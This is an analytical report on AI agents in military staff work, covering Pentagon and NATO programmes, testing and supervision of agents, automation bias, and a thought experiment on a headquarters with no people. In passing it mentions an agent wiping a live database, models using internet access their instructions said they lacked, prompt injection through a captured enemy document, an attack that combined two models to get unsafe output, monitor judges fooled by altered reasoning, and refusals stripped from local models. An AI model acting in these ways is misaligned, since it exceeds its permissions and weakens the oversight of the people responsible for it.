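The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", though Richard and colleagues doubt that current methods can support such broad assurances. The deputy secretary of war and the under secretary for research and engineering also review the project's results every month, according to the Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network* (2026). These reviews cover all seven of the Pentagon's "pace-setting" AI projects, which have deliberately aggressive timelines. The reviews should catch delays, but they aren't an independent check on safety.

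Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* reports several doubts. One comes from Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, who argued in 2025 that a language model can perform only a limited number of operations per token, so it will make things up when a task needs more. That limit applies to a fixed amount of text, but an agent can reason at greater length or hand a calculation to an ordinary program, so the argument is a weak reason to doubt Agent Network in particular.

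The practical doubts are more serious. Illia Pashkov, a technology company founder, has seen agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon, but he described one that wiped a company's live database. He worries most about confident agents that keep no log and have no person responsible for their decisions. A defence intelligence security official from outside the programme said many Pentagon offices were building agents and governing them all would be nearly impossible.

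Public evidence of Agent Network in use is hard to find. In November the Pentagon gave the office that leads it a new name, the Super Intelligence Office. Existing programmes continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

### What American staffs used in the Iran war

Maven is the system with a wartime record. It combines satellite images, radar, ship tracks and intelligence reports in one interface and helps identify targets. Its users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had enabled forces to strike more than 13,000 targets and had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*).

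Stanley considered "whether it works" a settled question. But a count of targets doesn't show whether they were the right targets or whether hitting them advanced the campaign. In September he was more cautious, telling a conference that the department was "really good" at tactical uses but not at connecting supply data for a war lasting months. Sustaining a long campaign is largely an operational-level problem.

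The clearest public example of changed staff work comes from US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo worldwide. Ryan Samuelson, its chief data and AI officer, described the work to Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*. The command moved data scientists from a separate building to the floor of its operations centre. Officers brought them problems, and the scientists had 24 hours to produce a first working version. They built about 33 applications in the first two weeks of the war.

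One of these tools was for the commander's political adviser, who received hundreds of pages of diplomatic cables. It read them as they arrived and summarised those likely to affect the command's work, such as reports of a country restricting flights through its airspace. Another tool reviewed a day's aircraft and cargo movements. Each morning the commanding general could ask what had happened and get a summary in about 15 seconds, including how many shipments were late. Four or five people had previously spent hours preparing that summary.

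This is a large saving on a real task, and the staff can check whether a shipment is late. Selecting cables is riskier because the adviser won't know if the tool leaves out an important one. Samuelson was describing his own team's work, and he reported no error rates.

The model inside such a tool can also change during a war. The Pentagon dropped Anthropic's models after the company insisted on contract limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers, including everything in Maven. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT and found Grok faster, but he was a party to the dispute and gave no measurements. Officers who had learned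 where the old model tended to go wrong would have had to learn this again for the new ones.

### Thunderforge and the Pacific and European commands

The plan to put Thunderforge in headquarters predates Agent Network. Breaking Defense reported that in March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit chose Scale AI to lead the prototype, which would combine language models with a data-sharing system from the defence company Anduril. The Pacific and European commands were to receive it first, according to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025).

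It is uncertain whether the two staffs now plan with Thunderforge. In autumn 2026, Scale AI advertised "real-world results" from both commands alongside its 36% time saving, but that is a supplier's description. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *USINDOPACOM AI Summit Focuses on Practical Integration* (2026) reports tests of AI in exercises without mentioning Thunderforge. Stanley's testimony covers AI at both commands and doesn't mention it either. These omissions aren't strong evidence that the project stalled, because Stanley's office doesn't run it and neither account is a complete list.

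Stanley also reports that European Command has made Maven its main command and control system, replacing an older shared map, and in May was still developing an "Agentic Warfighting" initiative as the next step. Pacific Command is working on a tool for decisions about supply and risk, but Stanley doesn't explain who would accept those risks.

### NATO's Maven

NATO bought a version of Maven in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's operations, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). The director of NATO's Maven task force, US Army Colonel Arnel David, told a conference that staffs were "drowning with data" and that AI applied to a single system gave an incomplete picture, according to AFCEA (2026), a military communications association. His team has eight people, according to another AFCEA report.

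Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (2026) reports that on 22 June 2026 the system reached full operational capability and received security accreditation for classified networks. David said this authorised its use for missions as well as exercises. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) usefully qualifies the capability as "technical". The software is ready and approved, but this doesn't establish how well headquarters make decisions with it.

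People from every Allied Command Operations headquarters took part in *Exercise STEADFAST DETERRENCE 2026*, which gave them a chance to use Maven, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *AI in Audacious Training* (2026) describes Maven as a shared workbench for the teams that design exercises. Such a workbench can speed up staff work without any agent pursuing a goal by itself, so NATO's adoption of Maven is better evidence of AI-assisted staff work than of agents on the staff.

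### GenAI.mil and the office work of war

Far more people use GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, which opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. ChatGPT and Grok joined it on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). All three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. The department expects staff to use ChatGPT for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, and users can build custom versions for repetitive jobs such as travel forms.

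Stanley reported 1.2 million users and more than 60,000 agents in May. Some of those agents search federal law or give guidance on the law of armed conflict, which a headquarters would otherwise seek from its legal adviser. The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) cites a Pentagon claim of "hundreds of thousands" of agents and objects that the department offered only the quantity of use as evidence of success. The objection seems right, because an agent that fills in travel forms adds as much to the count as one that advises on the law of war.

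One official told Vincent that the platform didn't let them build agents or connect it to their inbox, and that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems. The Pentagon was training sailors to build agents on the same platform, so the official may have meant more capable agents. Another official refused to look at any product that staff hadn't run through AI at least once. This rule forces staff to learn the tools, but it also makes them use AI even when it doesn't improve the work.

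Much of this work belongs to action officers, who write papers, prepare briefings and obtain agreement from other offices. Canter (2026), a former action officer, argues in *Automating the Action Officer* that their duties in the Pentagon have barely changed since 1956. He divides the work into five stages: a requirement arises, someone gets the assignment, that person analyses the problem, the analysis becomes a paper or briefing, and someone follows the decision through. He thinks agencies can automate much of this. Routing assignments and tracking their completion look easiest to automate first, because automation suits predictable work and many strategic assignments arrive vague or incomplete.

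Canter warns that too much automation would weaken officers' critical thinking and break the chain of human accountability. Uneven automation would leave teams working at different speeds. In the battery case, J2's agents might update the threat every ten minutes while J4 still estimated supplies once a day. The commander would then weigh a current threat to the airfield against yesterday's estimate for the port, although both would appear on the same screen.

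The podcast *AI Agents and the Unseen Work of War*, by Pessin and Panter (2026), makes a related case for using agents in the coordination, administration and logistics behind operations. Bill Pessin, a former Army logistics officer, has a commercial interest because he is now a senior vice president at Salesforce, which sells agents to the Pentagon. He also discusses the gap that separates plans and systems from the people who have to make them work. Some of the work that looks easiest to automate probably helps close that gap, such as the routine call to J4 that might reveal the broken cranes.

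### Nichols on agents as subordinates

Cody Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer, argues in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (2026) that agents acting on a commander's intent are subordinates, not tools. He therefore thinks the Pentagon's campaign to get everyone to "use" AI starts from the wrong idea. His model is mission command, in which a commander explains the purpose of an operation and leaves subordinates to decide how to achieve it.

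Nichols admits that an agent, unlike an officer, does not become answerable for how it uses the authority a commander delegates to it. The commander can retrain, relieve or punish an officer who misuses that authority. A commander can withdraw an agent, but it has no career to lose and, in law, no guilty mind. Nichols concludes that the commander must own every authority and every risk given to agents, including tasks that agents write and pass to other agents.

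One objection is that "subordinate" is then a misleading word. If being answerable is part of being a subordinate, agents are not subordinates, and the conclusion would hold equally if they were tools. Nichols could reply that the word reminds commanders to check qualifications, give clear orders and set limits. That is good advice, but a commander can follow it without regarding agents as subordinates.

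A commander who owns the risk can't blame the software if an agent moves the battery and a missile hits the port. Ownership should also discourage commanders from delegating more than they can supervise. But it doesn't give them the time or information to control the risk. A commander responsible for 10,000 agent actions a day can review very few of them, and might have to answer for choices that nobody could have caught. NATO's procedure expects risk owners to know which risk they are accepting, so ownership has to come with a limit on what agents may do.

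### Testing his three remedies

Nichols wants commanders to understand their agents, translate intent for them, and build trust by watching how they perform when cut off. Most of his practical evidence comes from a hobby, running dozens of agents on computers in his basement to look for underpriced AI hardware to buy. He concedes that "nobody audits me but me" and that his basement setup doesn't translate to combat.

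Nichols recommends looking at agents' results on individual tasks instead of an average score. In tests by METR, a research group that evaluates AI, Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six, yet twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Nichols would certify agents for particular missions, much as armed forces certify units. This is the best supported of his remedies, but his own example shows its limit. A person who can do the 30-hour task can usually do the ten-second one, so a certificate is much better evidence of ability on nearby tasks for a person than for an agent. Passing a test on moving a battery by road doesn't show that an agent will cope when a bridge on the route closes.

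There is less evidence that commanders can translate their intent for agents. Nichols cites earlier proposals and his own practice, in which he failed before he learned how. Buying hardware is a fairly easy case, because price and budget show whether an agent did what he wanted. A campaign commander may want to protect the port, preserve the air force and avoid a wider war, and agents would have to trade off these goals when they conflict.

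A statement of intent can also rest on a false premise. Nichols mentions three Anthropic evaluations that caused real-world incidents because the models had internet access their instructions said they lacked. He proposes orders that set abort criteria and escalation thresholds in advance. An order might tell the battery to protect the port until the ammunition ship has unloaded, and to stop and ask if the latest report on the ship is more than an hour old. A rule like this is easier to test than a general statement of intent.

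Watching agents when they are cut off has a practical problem, because a commander who has lost contact can't watch. The unit must either stage the disconnection in an exercise or read the agent's log later. A clean record can also mislead. If an agent fails on one mission in 20 and each mission is independent, its chance of completing 30 without a failure is:

$$0.95^{30} \approx 0.21 = 21\%$$

About one in five such agents would look perfectly reliable after 30 missions. Nichols points out that agents running on the same model may also fail together, whereas one soldier's bad day doesn't affect a thousand others.

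The cut-off test also suits a forward unit better than a headquarters. When a command post loses contact with higher command, its officers are still there to decide. Its more likely problem is losing access to the supplier's data centre. The smaller models Nichols prefers, which a unit runs on its own computers, would keep the agent running in that case, but running a model locally doesn't show that its judgement is sound.

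It also lets units remove the refusals that suppliers build into models, as Nichols does at home. He proposes training the altered models on the law of war and having officials retest them. But this fits poorly with his claim that subordinates differ from tools because they can choose to break a rule. Commanders sometimes need a subordinate who will refuse an order, and a unit that removes refusals may remove some of the useful ones.

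His proposed pilot is more persuasive than the comparison with subordinates. About six officers would each command an agentic unit for a year, with ten people in total, including a lawyer and an officer who certifies the software. They would begin with intelligence and cyber work and would not use lethal force. Each unit would record its model versions, orders, agents' taskings and human interventions. The Pentagon would count agents by whose authority they act under and by the missions they have passed tests for. The records and counts would be far more informative than GenAI.mil's totals.

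Parts of the American military are moving in this direction. Army Cyber Command has "mapped out" a whole cyber protection team made of agents, though the team is not yet in operation (Lawrence, 2026, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*). Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, and an internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). In June a national security memorandum ordered a rewrite of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons so that such systems "respect the chain of command". Nichols notes that the current directive excludes systems that aren't weapons, so an agent that only ranks the port and the airfield for a commander would probably fall outside it.

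## Testing and supervising agents on the staff

The Department of War promised "rigorous testing" of Agent Network, and Nichols would certify agents for particular missions. Both plans need tests that predict how an agent will behave once a staff relies on it. In August 2026, Richard and colleagues concluded that current methods for testing agents in command and control can support narrow claims about an agent but not broad ones about how a whole system will behave.

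The researchers screened 26 public documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices, from single metrics to required procedures. They also held a dozen interviews with specialists in military testing, procurement, AI evaluation and policy. For each practice, they identified the underlying assumptions about the system being tested, then checked whether typical properties of agents, such as persistent memory and delegation, undermine those assumptions.

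A headquarters might use an assurance case to show that a planning agent won't propose operations the force lacks the fuel to carry out. The case has three parts. The claim is that the agent won't propose such operations. The evidence might be 200 test missions in which it never did. The argument explains why the agent should behave in the headquarters as it did in the tests. This argument is easy to make for artillery shells, because one shell is much like the next, but it is the weak part of the case for agents. A developer could therefore pass every required test and still know little about the system in service. AI laboratories have trouble testing even a model on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic showed in July 2026 when they disclosed failures in their own evaluations.

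Richard and colleagues find eight assumptions behind established testing, which they sort into four groups.

| Group | What testers assume |
|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can describe in advance the system's possible behaviour, its inputs, and the tools and databases it will connect to |
| Stability | Repeated tests give comparable results, old results stay valid until someone changes the system, and its objective stays fixed |
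| Composability | Tests of the parts are a reliable guide to the whole |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system, and has the authority and time to stop it from doing harm |

### An agent that helps plan a campaign

One of their scenarios strains all four groups. A commander gives a planning agent a campaign objective, and the agent produces courses of action over many sessions, remembering its earlier work. It reorders its priorities without waiting for instructions when the enemy moves, the weather changes or new intelligence arrives. It delegates to three subagents, which model supply, strikes and intelligence collection, and an orchestrator merges their answers. Suppose the objective is to keep a port open for three months, and the agent passed its tests in May.

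Specifiability, or how fully testers can list in advance the situations an agent will face, weakens first. Testers can't try every situation, so they sort situations into classes and try one from each, which works only if the members of a class are alike. Richard and colleagues give the example of two proposals that each reassign one unit. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who files both under "unit reassignment" may try only the harmless one. The planning agent also chooses what to read, so nobody can list its inputs months in advance. A captured document might contain text that the model treats as an instruction, which would give the enemy a way to influence the plan.

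An agent's memory makes its behaviour less stable. If it inferred in June that the enemy wouldn't attack by sea, and has ranked its options accordingly ever since, it now behaves differently than it did in May. Existing procedures don't require a retest, because the software version hasn't changed. Two staffs that give it the same problem could also receive different plans, because each step builds on the one before and small differences grow. And if the agent lowers the priority of air defence, an observer can't tell from the output whether it has responded to new intelligence or misread the commander's intent.

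Testing each subagent separately can miss problems that arise when their work is combined, which is the problem of composability. The supply subagent might schedule the last convoy for day 20, while the strike subagent sends the aircraft that would protect it elsewhere on day 12. Each plan is valid on its own assumptions, so separate tests would reveal nothing wrong. A system can also be insecure even if each of its models is secure alone. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which attackers combined two models and obtained unsafe output 43% of the time, although each model alone complied with less than 3% of such attempts. The attackers had chosen that combination, so the figure isn't an estimate for a planning system.

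The officer supervising the agent needs a fairly accurate idea of what it is doing and what it will probably do next. Memory, shifting priorities and delegation all make that harder. Studies of earlier automation also suggest that more automation usually improves routine performance but leaves people worse at recovering when the automation fails.

Much of this is also true of officers, who remember, reorder their priorities and delegate. No exam can show how a J5 planner will behave three months into a war. Armed forces manage that uncertainty by watching officers at work for years, having them work alongside colleagues and holding them responsible. The comparison makes the weakness of testing seem less alarming, but it makes supervision more important.

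### What testing can still support

Richard and colleagues think testers can recover some confidence by approving an agent only for a bounded mission, such as drafting supply options for one port, instead of for "planning". Developers of self-driving cars do something similar when they define the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself. A campaign is harder to bound because the enemy has a strong incentive to create conditions that nobody listed.

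Testers should check the whole chain of steps as well as the finished plan. A good supply plan may rest on an out-of-date chart that happened not to matter this time. Reading every chain is laborious, so developers often have another language model judge them. But in the first benchmark of such judges with expert annotations, none did well on every type of task. In another study, changing an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions the same raised the judges' false positives by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues would therefore use these judges to decide what people should look at, not to certify anything.

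Enforceable limits are a stronger safeguard. Conventional software blocks any action that breaks a rule, but the rule has to be precise enough for a program to verify. Software can enforce "send nothing to the missile battery without the commander's approval", but nobody can make "protect the port" that precise.

Testers give the agent the same task many times, with its model, settings, tools and starting memory fixed, to measure how much its results vary between runs. This normal variation gives a monitor a baseline for picking out unusual behaviour later. An average success rate can hide a consistent fault, since an agent that succeeds in nine runs out of ten may fail in the tenth because it always mishandles the same kind of convoy.

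The last change is to let approvals expire. The authority that fielded the agent would have to keep renewing them, and a named owner would be accountable for the uncertainty that testing couldn't remove. In the port campaign, approval might lapse after 30 days, or as soon as someone connects a new database. The staff could also keep a frozen copy of the agent from May and occasionally feed it live information. If its outputs differ from the August agent's by more than the normal variation, the agent's accumulated memory is a likely cause, though the comparison wouldn't show which plan was better.

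These measures make an agent less useful. Freezing its memory, for example, would keep the May tests valid but stop the agent from learning anything about the campaign. Many of the methods are also new and untried in a headquarters.

Richard and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their work. They ran no experiments, found their interviewees through personal contacts, and inferred the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and test methods. They also note that classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. Most importantly, they name supervisability as the largest gap but don't assess it, because that requires studies of people.

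### Do military personnel defer to AI?

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they could then change their answer after receiving advice, half of it wrong, that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst.

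In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice alone, after adjustment for differences between the groups, the estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that distrust of AI was the more common error. The cadet figure is probably too high, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, and a cadet who kept that answer wasn't rejecting anything. The cadets completed 2,360 rounds, of which half were easier and four-ninths came with AI advice, so about 524 were easier rounds with advice. The analysis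 covers 516 rounds, which is close to that total. The same arithmetic casts doubt on the civilian figure.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and in 4.6% when told it was still being tested. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. But the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the cadets were responding to a claim about testing. If the planning agent's test results from May no longer apply in August, a "tested" label could lead officers to rely too much on the agent.

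The cadets' lower error rate is encouraging, but training may not have caused it, because the civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. The experiment also couldn't detect errors of omission, the kind an unopened shipping schedule causes, in which someone fails to act because the software raised no alarm.

Israeli military personnel in one study were more sceptical of AI than deferential to it. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes an experiment that Shereshevsky ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, in which participants decided whether to approve strikes. They were more willing to approve when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference.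 The resulting article, *Black Box Warfare*, covers two experiments with 2,015 personnel and a replica of a real targeting system, according to its abstract, which is quoted in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026).

Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias. But officers who approve fewer AI proposals aren't necessarily finding the bad ones, because they can distrust a machine without checking its work. The finding also may not extend to routine staff work, since a strike that may kill civilians gets more attention than the fortieth change to a supply schedule.

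A civilian experiment better resembles months of work with a dependable agent. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. On those, even very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right. Their accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

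Other work suggests that people can also err by ignoring the software. The National Intelligence University (2023) reports that experienced professionals were more accurate with AI agents that explained more, but engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated ones. Researchers at the University of New South Wales in Canberra ran realistic battlefield simulations and warned, in work published by the Australian Army Research Centre, that people may give no weight to such a tool's output. A headquarters therefore can't assume that its officers will approve whatever an agent proposes, or that they will check it properly. How they respond depends largely on the stakes, the agent's recent record and how much of its reasoning they can see.

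### When approval becomes a formality

The number of targets proposed may matter more than any individual's bias. Shereshevsky gives a hypothetical case in which a human process identifies 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system identifies 50 a day. A team that had an average of three and a half days for each target would then have 29 minutes, even if it worked around the clock. His argument is theoretical, and his main worry is that armed forces would attack many more lawful targets simply because they could. But at that rate, each proposal might also get very little review.

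Richard and colleagues describe the same pressure in a system that continuously proposes new tasks for units. The software determines how many proposals officers must judge, regardless of how many officers are on duty. Officers have the least time for each proposal when the fighting is heaviest, which is also when a mistake is likely to do the most harm.

The approval rate can't show whether the officer is really checking the agent's proposals. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals and 50 are wrong. An officer who catches every error and one who rejects 50 proposals at random both approve 950, but the second lets through all but two or three of the errors. An approval gate has become a formality when wrong proposals pass about as often as right ones. Richard and colleagues recommend recording each rejection and the reason for it. These records would soon distinguish the two officers, but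 they wouldn't reveal errors that both the officer and the agent missed.

Officers can approve an agent's work as a formality even when they have plenty of time to review it. The reviewer may see only the agent's own summary and have nothing to check it against. Rejecting a plan may be impractical if the agent needs three hours to produce another and the commander's board meets in one hour. The review may also come too late. If the agent ruled out an attack by sea in June, an officer who approves the finished plan in August may never learn that the agent made that choice. Kahn and colleagues point out that senior commanders can also cause the problem by issuing procedures in which they instruct staff to trust the software more than its accuracy warrants.

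An approval gate may even increase officers' trust in the proposals that pass through it. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about hypothetical AI systems in October 2023. The officers trusted systems more when the systems were precise and left people some control. The survey measured attitudes, not behaviour, but it suggests that an officer may check a proposal less carefully because someone else is supposed to approve it later. Policymakers may be making a similar assumption. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, say that AI tools that advise commanders have attracted little policy scrutiny because of a "flawed presumption" that they preserve human judgement.

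### Remedies for the reviewer

Adding a second reviewer may not reduce automation bias. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) describes a flight-simulator study in which crews were as prone to the bias as people working alone. Participants did better if researchers had told them about the bias and encouraged them to verify the system's output. In another simulator study, making people responsible for their overall performance or accuracy also reduced the bias. That finding gives some support to holding commanders accountable for what agents do, provided they have time to act on that responsibility.

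Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, would start earlier, with designers tracing how each exchange between a person and an AI could go wrong. Their example is an invented air traffic control system that recommends a landing order the controller can't understand in time. The controller might start ignoring the system, or follow it without understanding why. They also suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns in how often they accept recommendations. A sudden rise in approvals on the night watch would be worth investigating, though the cause could be either tired officers or a better agent.

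*Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* contains the most complete set of proposals for teams under time pressure. Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026), who work at the Dutch applied research organisation TNO, derived its six guidelines from earlier studies and two expert workshops.

| Guideline | What it could mean for the port campaign |
|---|---|
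| Anticipation | Forecast when the staff will have most to review, and prepare some decisions early |
| Adaptive task allocation | When work piles up, leave routine updates to the agent and urgent decisions to officers |
| Prepared routines | Rehearse a standard response to a missile threat before one appears |
| Adaptable information and tasks | Show a busy officer less, under rules the team agreed beforehand |
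| Trust calibration | Have the agent explain its proposals and prompt officers to question them |
| Continuous monitoring | Track errors, workload and stress, and reassign work when they rise |

Testers can establish the most about prepared routines. A rehearsed response has a clear beginning and end, so testers can try it many times and officers can learn what it should look like. Neerincx and colleagues also recommend deciding in advance when people should intervene. In the port campaign, an officer could review the agent's priorities every morning, before the subagents build a new plan on them. This review would catch the June decision about attacks by sea much sooner than an approval gate in August.

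Two of the other guidelines carry risks. Adaptive allocation gives the agent more freedom when officers are busiest and least able to notice a mistake. Neerincx and colleagues cite a 2010 study that found this approach greatly improved efficiency in a realistic command-and-control setting, but that doesn't show that officers still caught errors. Showing a busy officer less information reduces overload, but a person or program has to choose what to leave out. Neerincx and colleagues haven't tested the six guidelines together, and they say that better methods of evaluating such teams still need research.

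Tests of agents could start from NATO's work on assessing command and control. Richard and colleagues use measures from a NATO code of best practice to trace the consequences of weak testing, and one of their own criteria for effective command and control is that officers' reliance on a system should match its performance. A headquarters could measure this match in an exercise by planting known errors among an agent's proposals, then increasing the number of proposals each hour until officers stop catching them. Kahn and colleagues gave everyone ten rounds, so their experiment can't show at what rate officers start missing errors. If a staff knew that rate, commanders could limit the agent's output to what their officers can check.

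## A headquarters with no people

A headquarters could limit its agents to the rate at which officers catch errors, but it would lose much of the agents' speed. It could instead remove the officers. *What are all these people doing here?* (Ellis, 2025), a set of slides for a symposium in Stockholm, explores this option through a thought experiment called the Zero Person Headquarters. Richard Ellis, a consultant, had earlier worked on Britain's human-agent planning project.

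Ellis imagines a headquarters at the operational or higher tactical level in which AI and other computers carry out every function. It runs in the cloud and exchanges the usual messages with the headquarters above, beside and below it, and with host governments, aid organisations and the press. He uses it as a thought experiment rather than a proposal, to ask whether it could work, where it would need people, and whether it would need them only for now or always.

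People may still staff the levels above and below. In the battery case, agents would notice the enemy missiles, weigh the port against the airfield and order the launchers to move, and a human crew would drive them. Ellis doesn't specify whether a general at the higher headquarters would approve that order first or learn of it afterward. The difference matters because, with prior approval, the general would still be in command and would have lost only a human staff.

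### The case for removing the staff

Ellis thinks researchers have been too cautious. They tend to pick one small part of a process, build a tool to help a human operator with it, and leave the process as it was. The British tests fit this description. Such research can't show what agents might achieve by working directly with one another, or how many staff posts a headquarters could do without.

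He blames policy, a general mistrust of AI, outdated knowledge and a long history of underestimating computers. At the 2024 symposium he heard the remark that AI "makes errors that a human would never make". This is true, but people also make errors that software wouldn't, such as forgetting a message at the end of a night shift. The frequency and severity of each one's errors matter more than how strange they look.

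Ellis would therefore judge people and AI by the same criteria, including bias, correctness, availability, performance under stress and the consequences of losing them. He credits people with contextual judgement, persuasive communication and credibility, but they are slow, speak few languages and need a lot of support. An officer who works 12-hour shifts with no days off is still available only half the time, so every post on the watch needs at least two officers, plus the people who feed, house and guard them.

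An empty headquarters would respond faster, use more data, deploy quickly and need fewer supplies. It would also have no staff for the enemy to kill. Given Russia's losses of command posts in Ukraine, this may be the strongest argument for an empty headquarters. If officers stay in a command post only because their presence is reassuring, the force is risking their lives for little benefit.

Ellis compares a person with an AI system, but a staff is a group whose members have different training and make different mistakes. A J4 officer sometimes catches what J2 missed, while agents that share a model may all miss it. A fair test would compare a whole staff with a whole set of agents, and Ellis doesn't report one. His main evidence of progress is the gold-medal score that Google DeepMind's AI earned at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The score shows that people underestimate AI,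 but nobody can check a campaign plan the way graders check a proof.

### Ten obstacles

Ellis lists ten obstacles and leaves them open for discussion. They differ a great deal in how long they are likely to last.

| Obstacle | What kind of obstacle it is |
|---|---|
| Leadership | Mostly custom |
| Legal responsibility | Rules people could change, with a lasting reason behind them |
| Ethical judgement | Partly technology, partly a lasting reason for a person to decide |
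| Public communications and trust | Mostly public attitudes, which could change |
| Diplomacy and outside relationships | Technology for routine contact, a lasting reason for commitments |
| Scalability and interoperability | Technology and common standards |
| Loss of tacit knowledge | Technology at first, then a lack of practice |
| Career structures | Rules people could change |
| Support for AI infrastructure | Technology |
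| Need for new AI capabilities | Technology |

A headquarters with no people would have engineering problems, but none of them requires a person to make a decision. It would still depend on data centres, technicians and cables, so an enemy with no command post to bomb would attack those instead. Suppliers are another weak point. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders American agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that troops depend on.

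Officers' careers and their tacit knowledge both depend on staff work. Armed forces can rewrite their promotion rules, but majors who never serve on a staff may become generals who have never learned to judge the risks they are responsible for. Recording conversations would capture some of what officers know, such as which cranes are broken, but officers gain that kind of knowledge by doing the work. After ten years of empty headquarters, few people could take over when the network failed. This is a good reason to keep officers in practice, but it doesn't show that any particular decision needs an officer.

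A headquarters with no people would have no staff to lead, so the remaining leadership problem would concern the troops. Few soldiers ever meet an operational commander, and an order written by software could look much the same as any other. But a battalion told to hold a ridge while others withdraw may still want to know that a person made that decision and will answer for it. Soldiers might get used to the change, and armed forces could use exercises to find out whether they do. Public trust could also grow if the headquarters built a good record, and human spokespeople could keep working from the capital.

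Diplomacy is harder to automate. Software can translate, draft and schedule in more languages than any liaison officer, but an ally that asks whether the force will defend its port next week wants a promise, and that promise is credible only if a government commits to it. NATO members also lend the alliance only limited authority over their troops, so a government that distrusted a headquarters with no people could keep its brigade at home.

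Ethical judgement involves both ability and authority. Nous Group's consultancy paper *The human firewall* says that "only humans can weigh" legitimacy, alliance politics and the risk of escalation. Ellis distrusts such claims, with some reason. Four language models have already passed the US Army War College's oral examination in strategy, so a claim about what AI can't do may soon be out of date.

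The argument from authority holds however capable AI becomes. A model can't establish how much danger to dockworkers is acceptable in return for keeping a port open, because that depends on what a country is willing to accept. Someone with authority from that country has to choose, but that person doesn't have to work in the headquarters. A good model can describe the consequences of each choice, perhaps better than a human staff could.

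### What the law requires of commanders

The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977. The duty of precaution requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, to choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The duty of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but accepts the core of both duties.

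The duty of precaution covers planners, so it applies to staff work. A J5 officer who puts a bridge on a target list must take care in doing so, whatever weapon destroys the bridge. The protocol also requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, so even moving the air-defence battery through a town carries legal duties.

An empty headquarters has nobody to owe legal duties. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) that international law governs human decisions and does not account for the new realities of digital warfare. He is writing about drones, but the problem is at least as serious in a headquarters, where software might make hundreds of linked choices before anyone fires.

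Passing the duties to whoever switched the headquarters on could work for a single attack on a known target. But it works badly for a three-month campaign, because proportionality depends on the military advantage expected when the attack takes place. A general who authorises the campaign in May can't judge the advantage of destroying a particular bridge in July.

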